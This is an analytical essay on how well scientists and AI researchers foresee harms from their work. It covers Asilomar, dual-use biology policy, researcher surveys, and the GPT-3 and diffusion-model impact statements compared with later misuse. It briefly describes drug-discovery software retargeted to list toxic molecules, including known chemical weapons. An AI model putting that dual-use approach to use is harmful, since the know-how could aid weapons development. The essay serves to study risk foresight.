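The scientists at the Asilomar conference were mainly worried about accidents. Harmless microbes might acquire genes that made them resistant to antibiotics, able to produce toxins or able to cause cancer, and might then infect laboratory workers, reach the public or disturb ecosystems. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Minimal-risk work needed only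 laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while high-risk work required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Researchers were also to use weakened bacteria that could not thrive outside the laboratory. The organisers advised against a few experiments for the time being, including those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

Berg and colleagues expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and thought it "impossible to foresee the entire range of all potential experiments". They therefore recommended annual meetings to reassess the risks, and research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. Collingridge would probably have approved of this approach, because the rules could change when the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

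Most of the fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be wrong. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident. Nine years later, Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, put the number at hundreds of millions, with no documented hazard to public health from the technology. Scientists also learned that genes move between species in nature, which removed much of the fear that their experiments were crossing a natural barrier.

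Paul Berg and Maxine Singer helped to organise the conference, so they were judging their own work. The precautions may also have prevented the harm. But governments gradually relaxed the rules, and by 1995 most of this work was unregulated, some high schools taught it, and the predicted diseases still had not appeared. This suggests that the fears about ordinary experiments were false alarms. The record is less informative about the most dangerous experiments, which far fewer laboratories have attempted.

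The conference set aside biological warfare and other misuse, as well as genetic screening, gene therapy and the environmental effects of modified crops. Berg and Singer explain that it did so deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed too speculative. Berg later wrote that they had been "still far in the future". That was wrong about weapons, because the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to apply the new genetics to germ warfare by the time of the conference. Modified food and genetic discrimination took longer to become public controversies, but by 1995 Berg and Singer described both as current issues.

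The participants' optimism was no more accurate. They expected useful products soon, but few arrived until the mid-1980s. Berg and Singer add that very few people at the meeting foresaw how widely the technology would spread.

### A survey of early warnings

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for past efforts that resembled preparing for advanced AI. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) defines a prescient action as one that people take decades ahead to address a severe and complex problem, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether the effort is working. The group collected 20 possible cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward. Researcher Rick Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each and scored it out of 10.

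Szilárd's secrecy campaign, which AI Impacts had already studied in depth and included for comparison, scored highest at 7.24. Antibiotic resistance was second at 7.11. Asilomar, the other comparison case, scored 5.70, and the average was 5.6. AI Impacts found no clear example of a prescient action among the new leads, but thought six deserved further study.

The historical cases differed most from AI in how much feedback people got. A high score meant that people had to prepare with little chance to learn from mistakes, which is how many researchers see the problem of controlling very advanced AI. The historical cases averaged only 3.8, and none scored above 7. For example, people preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts offers two explanations, and the survey does not show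 which is right. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those working on AI will get some too, or AI may be an unusual problem.

The ranking cannot prove much else either, because its scores are uncertain. Korzekwa also gave low and high estimates for each case, and the high estimates were on average 80% larger than the low ones. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score, so a few more hours of reading could easily change the ranking.

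Mistakes about dates matter especially because years of warning carried 20 of the 44 points of weight in the total score. AI Impacts states that Fleming spoke more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but Fleming's own lecture contradicts this. Under the survey's formula, 20 years' warning earns 9.6 out of 10 and no warning earns 2.75. If Korzekwa scored Fleming on 20 years, changing that to zero would lower the total by about 3.1 points, to near 4.0, which is below Hurricane Katrina's score. A defender could reply that the real threat was widespread resistance, which came later than the first cases.

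The scores also do not measure whether anyone's predictions were right. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which AI Impacts describes as based on a highly dubious prediction, received 5.99, more than Asilomar. The survey is useful as a list of cases to study, but it can't show how often early warnings succeed.

### Biologists who did not see it coming

Szilárd and Fleming were looking for possible harms, but in 2001 an Australian team found one by accident while trying to control wild mouse populations. The researchers had altered the mousepox virus, and the new version killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the resulting fear that someone could make a smallpox virus that vaccines would not stop.

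Democracy Now! reported at the time that the team ended the project after internal discussion and made the result public. The Australian government judged publication the safer choice, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Szilárd, by contrast, had wanted to keep knowledge of a danger from people who would exploit it.

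Whether the team could have known is disputed. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in an article published the same year that earlier research made the outcome predictable. They may be right, but they already knew the result when they wrote.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked for a small American company whose software proposed new drugs and avoided toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the team set the software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, and without any laboratory experiments, the software had listed thousands of possible poisons, including known chemical weapons. Urbina and colleagues wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that the possibility of misuse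 had never occurred to them before the invitation, although they had worked on toxic substances for years.

Nobody made the substances, and a list of molecules is several difficult steps away from a weapon. The case is still an unusually clear test of foresight, because the researchers already had the software and the knowledge, and they saw the danger almost as soon as somebody asked them to look for it. A similar question would have been much less likely to help the mousepox team, because they would have had to predict a biological result that surprised them.

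### Asking biologists to flag their own work

For more than a decade, US policy has relied on researchers to notice when their own work is dual-use. The reason given in an official announcement, carried in Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013), was that researchers are "often best poised to understand the potential misuse" of what they produce. This argument is sensible, but Urbina's team had not thought about the potential misuse of their work, even though they were as well placed as anyone to do so.

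The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) keeps this first step and adds penalties. Scientists who apply for federal money must decide whether their project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, they analyse the risks and benefits with a committee at their own institution. Before any award, an independent national body reviews the project. Scientists must keep checking as the work proceeds, and if it becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails "to recognize and report" unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

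Scientists have to flag a danger only if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A team planning the mousepox experiment could have honestly concluded that its risks didn't meet this standard. The duty to stop and report would then have mattered more than the forecast.

Urbina's experiment would probably fall outside the policy, which covers biological agents and prohibits purely computational research only if it involves a country, institution or person the government considers a concern. A new federal group will monitor the overlap between AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive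 Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules also generally do not cover privately funded work, apart from controls on certain listed pathogens and toxins.

There is little public evidence about how accurately biologists recognize which of their own projects could be misused. In a 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15% of the life scientists who replied had changed something about their work because of concern over misuse. Most of those invited did not reply, and the answers can't show whether the scientists were concerned about the projects most open to misuse.

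Evidence from the older rules is mostly indirect. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label had failed to clearly identify which research needed extra scrutiny. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, complained that a federal panel set up to review the riskiest experiments under a 2017 policy saw only a handful and approved almost all of them. The small number might mean that scientists and agencies overlooked dangerous projects, or that there were few to find. Only an independent check of projects that nobody flagged could show which is true.

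The 2026 policy allows for such a check, since the national review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If 100 out of 10,000 "no" answers were wrong, auditors who checked 2,500 and recognised every error should find about 25. That would give the first good estimate of how many dangerous projects scientists miss. But the audits are optional, and although the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, the policy does not require it to publish what the audits find.

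An executive order of May 2025 called for the policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the national body and 17 November for guidance from funding agencies. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH to the scientists it funds, keeps projects already identified as potentially dangerous paused until NIH has set out its own requirements.

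### Which cases people remember

Szilárd is famous because the bomb worked. If splitting uranium had released too few neutrons, as Fermi at first thought likely, hardly anyone would now read his secret patent from the 1930s, which named no workable fuel. Most false alarms are forgotten. Asilomar is an exception. The main fears raised there did not come true, but people remember it because scientists had never before halted their own research in this way.

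Histories can greatly overstate how often warnings prove correct, because disasters attract attention. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings and 20 come true. Historians record 18 of those 20, but only 10 of the 980 false alarms. Their readers would find that 18 of 28 warnings, or 64%, were correct, when the true figure was 2%.

Famous failures of foresight are just as unrepresentative. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is remembered because it was so wrong, while nobody collects cases where an eminent scientist dismissed a wild idea and was right. The mousepox experiment and Urbina's software became well known because the researchers published accounts of their surprise. Historians would find no trace of a team that noticed a danger early and quietly chose a different experiment, or of one that never noticed the danger and was lucky enough to avoid harm.

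## What researchers say in interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask researchers about ideas they quietly dropped. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that a supervisor had turned down a proposal because it could have harmful uses. Interviews and surveys cover ordinary projects like this one. Their weakness is that researchers are describing their own conduct and know which answers sound responsible.

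### Twenty computer scientists

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American research universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. Nine worked mainly in AI, and the rest in areas such as security, robotics and accessibility. All did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems used by the public.

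All 20 researchers said that considering unintended consequences was important, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none. They considered them when a grant application or a conference required a statement, or when somebody happened to raise a worry in a lab meeting.

Eighteen of the researchers had already seen their work have unintended consequences. One released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its faults, and the researcher spent nights debugging it. Another read Reddit comments about a video of her project, realised that she had overlooked something, and changed her research topic. Thirteen people described how such an experience had affected their later decisions.

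The interviewers counted good unintended consequences as well as bad ones, and included those that appeared during testing. One problem was caught before release, when people trying out a content-sharing application found some of the material inappropriate, so the researcher spent longer on moderation. The figure of 18 therefore shows that surprises are common, but not that nearly everyone's research had hurt the public.

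### Four ways to set the question aside

Some researchers do the research and "let policymakers or someone else think" about its effects, though interviewees mostly attributed this attitude to colleagues. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), a critique of machine learning research, summarises a similar excuse as "This is Too Hard, Let Practitioners Worry". It argues that researchers who present their methods as general and detached from any application can speculate about social effects without being held accountable for their claims.

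One of the 20 researchers had worked on a computer vision project that eventually made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this, but came to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us." Examining the project's aims at the start, as Liebert and Schmidt advise, would probably have revealed the harm, since it could be predicted from the funder's purpose.

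Others trust their university's research ethics board. One interviewee thought the board removed most of the foreseeable negative effects of the projects it reviewed. But the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs these boards, excludes effects on society from their review. A board will ask whether the volunteers in a voice-copying study agreed to be recorded, but not whether criminals will use the finished method for fraud. Several interviewees knew about this limit, and one pointed out that many AI projects have no human participants and so may never come before a board.

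Good intentions also reassure researchers. A professor of language technology said her research was meant to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". Urbina's drug-discovery company had an equally good purpose, but reversing one setting was enough to make its software propose poisons.

Many researchers thought their work was too minor or at too early a stage to do harm. One said that anyone wanting to generate fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model." None of these researchers could say at what stage a project would become worth checking for harms.

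Researchers who believe their own paper won't contribute to serious harm are usually right, which makes the belief hard to argue against. If one paper in 1,000 contributes to serious harm, an author who expects theirs not to will be right 99.9% of the time. But a field that publishes 20,000 papers a year will still produce 20 that do, and the researchers who wrote them will have had the same good reason not to look for possible harms.

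People within a single lab can also leave the responsibility to each other. Doctoral students told Do and colleagues that they relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors believed that students were prepared because most now take an ethics course. One new professor felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it."

### Concern about misuse in language technology

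Anonymous surveys give people less reason to appear conscientious. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues asked people who work on language technology about the possible misuse of their research. The survey ran from April to June 2022, and 48 people completed it.

Of the 48 respondents, 77% called the issue somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, so at least 15 considered it important without often thinking about it. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but did not explain how they could tell. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

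The respondents worked on 180 different tasks between them and readily named dangers from these tasks, including disinformation, oppression of marginalised groups, surveillance, fraud, censorship and plagiarism. They tended to discuss misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists.

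Concern among researchers is probably lower than these figures suggest. Of the 256 people who began the survey, more than four-fifths did not finish, and those who cared about misuse were probably more likely to continue. The share of researchers who take no precautions is therefore probably higher than 31.8%. Not every respondent was sympathetic, though, and one commented, "Please don't ruin science."

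*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published from 2019 to August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of possible harms, and companies had made dealing with them more routine, but many people still lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025. It found that 64% of the academics and professionals opposed letting companies train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 90% of the public. This opinion is about the industry in general, so someone can hold it and still believe, like the creator of the fake-news model, that their own project is harmless.

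### What makes developers picture harm

In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues give a more favourable account of how AI developers think. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed five executives and 64 people building AI in universities and companies. Most had given some thought to the distant effects of their ideas, and what they imagined depended on the kind of surprise they had encountered in their work.

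Technical surprises encouraged what Hagtvedt and colleagues call bright imagining. For example, one developer built a network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and was delighted that it also sorted the drugs into groups, which he had not intended. People who had many such experiences tended to see AI as almost magical and its dangers as remote. They considered harm, but kept it separate from their daily work. For example, they avoided military projects, wanted an off switch, or called for regulation that other people would write. One man who worked on medical AI said that researchers like him "do not care too much about what the future might bring."

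Developers usually began to imagine harms when they met people outside their technical circle. One saw fear in the eyes of people trying out his healthcare robot. An intern found that an image system was miscounting pedestrians and bicycles, and began to worry about a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. These developers were more likely to feel personally responsible and to build limits into the product. One had built an AI that designed games, and he made it wait for a human artist to email back each piece of work so that it could never produce 300 games in a day and replace the people involved.

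About half the sample leaned towards bright imagining and about 30% towards dark, though most did some of both. Nine people showed no dark imagining, and one showed no bright imagining. The frequencies differ because technical surprises happen often, whereas a developer may go years without watching a stranger use the product.

This seems to conflict with the study by Do and colleagues, whose interviewees did not look ahead. Part of the difference is in what the interviewers counted as looking ahead. A developer who speculates about mass unemployment is imagining consequences but is not checking a particular project for them. Both studies found that researchers tend to think about harm after an event has prompted them to. Such events will not reveal harm to many victims, such as the women DeepNude hurt, who would never have taken part in a user test of pix2pix.

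The evidence for a link between surprise and imagination comes from people's memories of their own careers. Developers who were already worried may have sought out users and philosophers, or remembered those meetings better. Hagtvedt and colleagues also say they cannot tell which approach reduces harm more. The game developer's limit, for instance, would not stop a competitor from building a faster version.

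### "What could go wrong?"

The clearest sign that researchers can name harms comes from a small survey by Jantunen, Meyes and colleagues (2024), in *Researchers' Concerns on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. They gave 33 AI researchers, from 10 universities in Germany and Finland, short stories about five fictional systems:

- a self-driving family car
- a program that selects job applicants for interview
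- a pharmacy chatbot that a customer mistakes for a person
- a system that monitors a man with Alzheimer's disease in his home
- deepfake software that finishes a film while its lead actress is in a coma

After each story, they asked, "What could go wrong?" They left out the word "ethics" to avoid steering the answers.

The respondents were not specialists in the effects of AI on society. Nine had spent no research time on the subject and 16 had spent a little, together three-quarters of the group. They still gave 161 usable answers, almost one for every story. The most common concern was physical harm (47 mentions), followed by limited training data (41), human rights and inaccurate models (39 each), and bias or unfairness (38).

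Some answers went beyond what the stories suggested. Jantunen and colleagues had written the pharmacy story with psychological harm in mind, but respondents mentioned physical harm almost as often (13 times, compared with 15 for psychological harm). Respondents also tended to overlook financial harm to individuals, which came up only seven times across all five stories.

Jantunen and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are well attuned to the effects of AI on people and society. Their test was easier than foreseeing harms in practice, though, because each story already described who was using the system and for what. A researcher who invents a method has to guess both. It is much easier to say what could go wrong with an app that undresses women in photographs than with a method for turning one kind of picture into another. The stories also drew on well-known themes in AI ethics, and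 none of the respondents had to criticise their own systems.

The total number of concerns also overstates the number of harms, because it includes causes as well as effects. Jantunen and colleagues counted 258 causes of trouble, such as poor data, and 232 effects, such as injury. There were about three concerns per answer, of which only 1.4 were effects.

### Ability, attention or incentive

People who rarely look for harms can evidently name some when asked. They might not look because they don't know how, because they don't think to, or because looking has downsides for them. Training would help those who don't know how, and a well-timed question would help those who don't think to, but neither would do much for a researcher who has good reasons not to look.

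Many of the 20 computer scientists blamed a lack of ability. They wanted guidelines, checklists and examples of past mistakes, and one said it was "extremely difficult" to predict what could go wrong before seeing a system in the real world. But none reported having used any of the existing brainstorming tools. Those tools often suit product teams better than researchers, which may partly explain this, but researchers who felt a strong need for a method would presumably have looked for one.

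Inattention explains cases such as Urbina's, where a conference invitation was enough to make the danger obvious, but it does not explain why some people dismiss the question even when asked directly. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. The organisation's governance team gave data scientists templates, training and personal coaching. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Another skipped the fairness section of a form, and one team filled in its risk templates afterwards to satisfy clients.

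Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught these data scientists to associate AI harm with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on written notes because they could not make recordings. But they observed people at work directly, which is rarer and in some ways more informative than relying on people's own accounts.

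The same team later asked 29 practitioners to identify harms from their own projects, focusing on one type of unfairness at a time. Without help, they named about 1.4 harms each and took five to eight minutes. In a second task, practitioners who read vivid stories about how their own system might hurt someone named 2.3 on average and spent three times as long as they had on the first. Most of them had evidently stopped the first task well before they ran out of ideas, although the stories may have supplied some of the extra harms.

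Incentives would explain why they stop. A researcher who spends a month looking for harms has a month less for research, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. "I want to keep going," one of the 20 said, describing the temptation to get results rather than stop and think about consequences. In 1939 Joliot's team refused to delay its fission papers, partly because it feared that rivals would publish first, and academic careers still depend on publishing quickly. Researchers at companies also face commercial pressure.

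Researchers also face obstacles to being open about harms. One interviewee said that researchers describe the impact of their work positively to win grants. Two others discovered harmful effects after publication and wanted to warn their colleagues, but could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new research.

Lack of time is also a flattering excuse, and it does not fit everything people said. The professor who saw no sense in worrying had enough time but believed her work was safe. A better test would give some researchers a paid week to look for harms in their own projects and compare their lists with those of colleagues who didn't get the week, but none of these studies did that. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence about causes is mostly people's own explanations.

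A lack of attention and incentive seems to be a bigger obstacle to naming broad kinds of harm than a lack of ability, because people with little practice can name them within minutes. Predicting how a harm will come about, how large it will be and when it will happen is much harder, and none of these studies required anyone to do it.

### Whether the named harms came true

None of these studies checked the answers against later events. That would be impossible for the five fictional systems, such as the pharmacy chatbot, because they don't exist. The language-technology survey comes closer to a test of foresight, because its respondents described dangers in their own fields in the spring of 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fraud, plagiarism and disinformation all look like good predictions now, but they were so broad that they were almost certain to come true, and respondents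 gave no dates or probabilities.

The respondents rated how easily others could misuse each task, from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8, slightly below psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language) at 4.0 and well above text mining at 2.7. These ratings are easier to test because someone could compare the ranking with records of actual misuse. But some averages may rest on as few as three answers, so a wrong ranking might mean very little.

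Researchers' recollections can't replace such a comparison. The 18 computer scientists already knew how things had turned out when they described consequences that had surprised them, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that they may have misremembered what they had expected. Do and colleagues also warn that interviewees may have exaggerated their concern and played down the trouble their work had caused.

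Anonymity makes people more candid but their predictions harder to check. Jantunen and colleagues do not know who most of their respondents were, and Kaffee and colleagues grouped the harms into categories such as "crime" and "surveillance". If one of those 48 people described in 2022 exactly how criminals would later misuse a particular model, the published results would not show it.

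## What machine learning papers predicted and what followed

Impact statements are easier to check than anonymous answers because each has named authors, a date and a link to a particular piece of work. Researchers published almost 1,900 with their NeurIPS papers in 2020, the year the conference made them compulsory. Enough time has now passed to compare some of them with what happened.

### Thirty-five preprints

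Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of these statements from accepted papers that were online before the conference. They looked for what Clarke called "failures of imagination" and found several kinds that recurred.

Some authors overlooked groups of people whom a system might hurt in ordinary life, such as job applicants it wrongly rejects. They wrote about benefits to companies or governments, and thought of harm only as war or disaster. A typical claim was that the work was "academic in nature" and posed no foreseeable risk in "defense, security, and other sensitive fields".

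Others blamed later users. One group warned that "some engineers" might deliberately use its algorithm to damage the system they were designing, but did not ask whether the algorithm made this easy. Authors also mistook technical progress for social benefit. One paper described its impact as the method's possible use in robotics, a field that might revolutionise technology, but did not explain who would benefit.

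Theorists often claimed that the question of harm did not apply to their work. One statement said the work was "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Some authors were certain that no harm would follow. One group admitted that its method could fail in extreme circumstances and confuse engineers, but wrote that this "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". A few weighed the harms against unrelated benefits and concluded that the benefits were greater.

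Some of these are not failures of imagination. A researcher who writes that engineers might misuse an algorithm has imagined the misuse but declines responsibility for it. Boyarskaya and colleagues also judged how the authors reasoned, not whether their predictions came true. The group that was certain its work would do no harm may well have been right, since most papers never hurt anyone.

They also found better habits. Some authors considered the effects on several groups separately, or admitted that they could not tell what their work would lead to. Some examined the risks of their own safeguards, such as people relying too heavily on an automated method. The most useful statements gave concrete examples, such as that people who label data for a living might lose that work. Hu and colleagues considered effects on researchers, engineers and society separately, but they also wrote the warning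 about "some engineers", so their paper appears among both the good and the bad examples.

As a remedy, Boyarskaya and colleagues proposed that researchers ask three sets of questions:

- Who are the stakeholders, including people who never use the system, and how much control do they have? A professor whom students rate online is affected by the ranking without being its user.
- What are the system's affordances, meaning the things its design lets people do?
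- In what context will people use it, and what could it damage there, such as someone's income, dignity or health?

They also wanted researchers to consult the people affected and experts from other fields. They did not test whether any of this improves predictions.

Authors may foresee more harms than they include in their statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of NeurIPS authors in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Authors who want reviewers to like a paper may also prefer not to dwell on its worst possible misuse.

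### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could write several paragraphs people found hard to distinguish from human writing. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text" could benefit from such models. This could hardly turn out to be wrong, so it earns little credit. But they also named eight more specific harms, which fared as follows by late 2026:

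- Misinformation: hit. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, although none had gained much of an audience.
- Spam: hit. Barracuda, a security company, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025.
- Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money): hit. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using AI-written text for this.
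- Pretexting, or inventing a false identity or story to win someone's trust: hit. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities.
- Fraudulent academic essays: hit. The Guardian found almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities in 2023–24, about 5.1 for every 1,000 students.
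- Abuse of legal and governmental processes: undecided. Brown and colleagues did not explain what they meant. Lawyers have filed many AI-written documents that cite invented cases, but mostly through carelessness.
- Stereotyped or demeaning content: hit, although this was more a measurement than a prediction. GPT-3 already associated 83% of 388 occupations with men more than with women.
- Energy use: hit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected that use to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI.

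Brown and colleagues played down GPT-3's energy use, pointing out that the trained model could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. That was accurate for one user, but it gave little idea of the total once hundreds of millions of people used such models.

Brown and colleagues were more careful in predicting who would misuse the model and when. They monitored forums where people discussed fraud and malware, and found some talk about an earlier model, GPT-2, but no successful use of it. They also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed hackers. These hackers seemed to have little reason to invest in language models because nobody could yet control the content well. Brown and colleagues therefore judged that the threat from less skilled criminals was "not immediate", but expected that researchers would "eventually" make models consistent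 and steerable enough to interest malicious users.

This is probably the best prediction in the statement, because it identifies what would have to change first. Within two years, OpenAI had made its models much easier to steer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the method, warns that models that follow instructions better are "also easier to misuse". In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups.

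The conclusion "not immediate" was also convenient for OpenAI, which opened GPT-3 to outside developers two weeks later, and it was wrong about at least one kind of misuse. In spring 2021 OpenAI learned that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. Brown and colleagues had not named sexual content among the possible misuses.

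### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time, so that it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. The idea was several years old when *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, June 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images. Most of the popular image generators of the next few years used it. The paper's impact statement lists four harms in fewer than 300 words.

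Researchers expected people to fake pictures and videos of "high profile figures for political purposes". This prediction was correct but easy to make, since Rappler (2019) had already reported on suspected deepfakes of political leaders in Gabon and Malaysia. In March 2023, the investigator Eliot Higgins used an image generator to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, and millions of people saw them. The scale has been smaller than many feared. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024.

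Ho and colleagues also thought that better models might make fakes harder to detect, and they were right. Ojha, Li and Lee found in 2023 that detectors trained on an older type of generator often classified diffusion images as real.

The third predicted harm, bias copied from the training data, also occurred. In 2023, Bloomberg used Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model, to generate pictures of judges. About 3% showed women, although women were 34% of American judges.

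Their most original prediction was that biased pictures would spread across the internet and developers would train new models on them, making the bias grow. Experiments have since shown that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety. It is less clear whether this has made the image generators people use more biased, because developers also filter their data and adjust their models.

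### The harm they left out

Ho and colleagues did not mention sexualised fake images, which have become one of the most serious harms from image generators. They could have known about them, because DeepNude had come out a year earlier, using a method from their own university. In October 2019 the security company Deeptrace published a count of 14,678 deepfake videos online. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) reported that 96% of them were pornographic, mostly with the faces of famous women, so at most about 590 could have been political. Fortune (2019) quoted Deeptrace's forecast that DeepNude "will likely continue to spread and mutate like a virus".

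That forecast came true, partly through diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to depict a particular person, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not all of these models were meant for making sexual images, which the main hosting site banned, but many had labels suggesting that they were.

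For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 fake sexual images over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the website 4chan where people request them. People had made more than two-fifths of the images with Stable Diffusion or related models. About 56% of the images depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research on other sites. The researchers' software for recognising celebrities was right only 88% of the time, but errors of that size would not explain such a large difference. One board can't represent the whole internet, however. They also cite an estimate that users of Grok, a chatbot with an image generator, made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

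Diffusion models made an existing harm easier to inflict and extended it to many more victims, but not all of this harm can be attributed to diffusion research. DeepNude worked without it, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) points out that undressing apps do not disclose which models they use.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but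 apps still online* (2026).

Ho and colleagues left out pornography, but not necessarily because they failed to foresee it. They wrote that generative models had "numerous well-known malicious uses" and then described one. They may have thought pornography too obvious to mention, or too awkward for a technical paper. The first of Boyarskaya and colleagues' questions would have made it harder to leave out, because the people most at risk from an image generator are those in the pictures, who may never use it. Ho and colleagues had trained one of their models on photographs of celebrities' faces.

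The later NeurIPS checklist would not have helped much. As reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), it gives "Deepfakes for disinformation" as its example of a harm from better image generators, so authors who follow that example will repeat the same omission.

### What neither group mentioned

Neither group mentioned that people might become emotionally dependent on chatbots. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may have chosen to use it more. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. Parents have sued the company Character.AI, and one mother alleged that its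 chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide.

The omission is unsurprising in a paper on image generation but more surprising in the GPT-3 paper, even though GPT-3 only continued text and was not yet a chatbot. Brown and colleagues mentioned virtual assistants as a possible use of language models, and suggested training future models on human feedback, a method OpenAI later used to produce ChatGPT. It was also well known that people could become attached to chatbots. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and was disturbed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

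Brown and colleagues probably missed emotional dependence because they followed a traditional security assessment, which identifies who might attack, with what resources and for what gain. That method works well for phishing, which needs a criminal, but is poorly suited to emotional dependence, where the user wants the conversation and the company wants a satisfied customer.

The same method would miss false answers that users believe. Brown and colleagues discussed deliberate falsehoods. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers said they had believed the cases were real.

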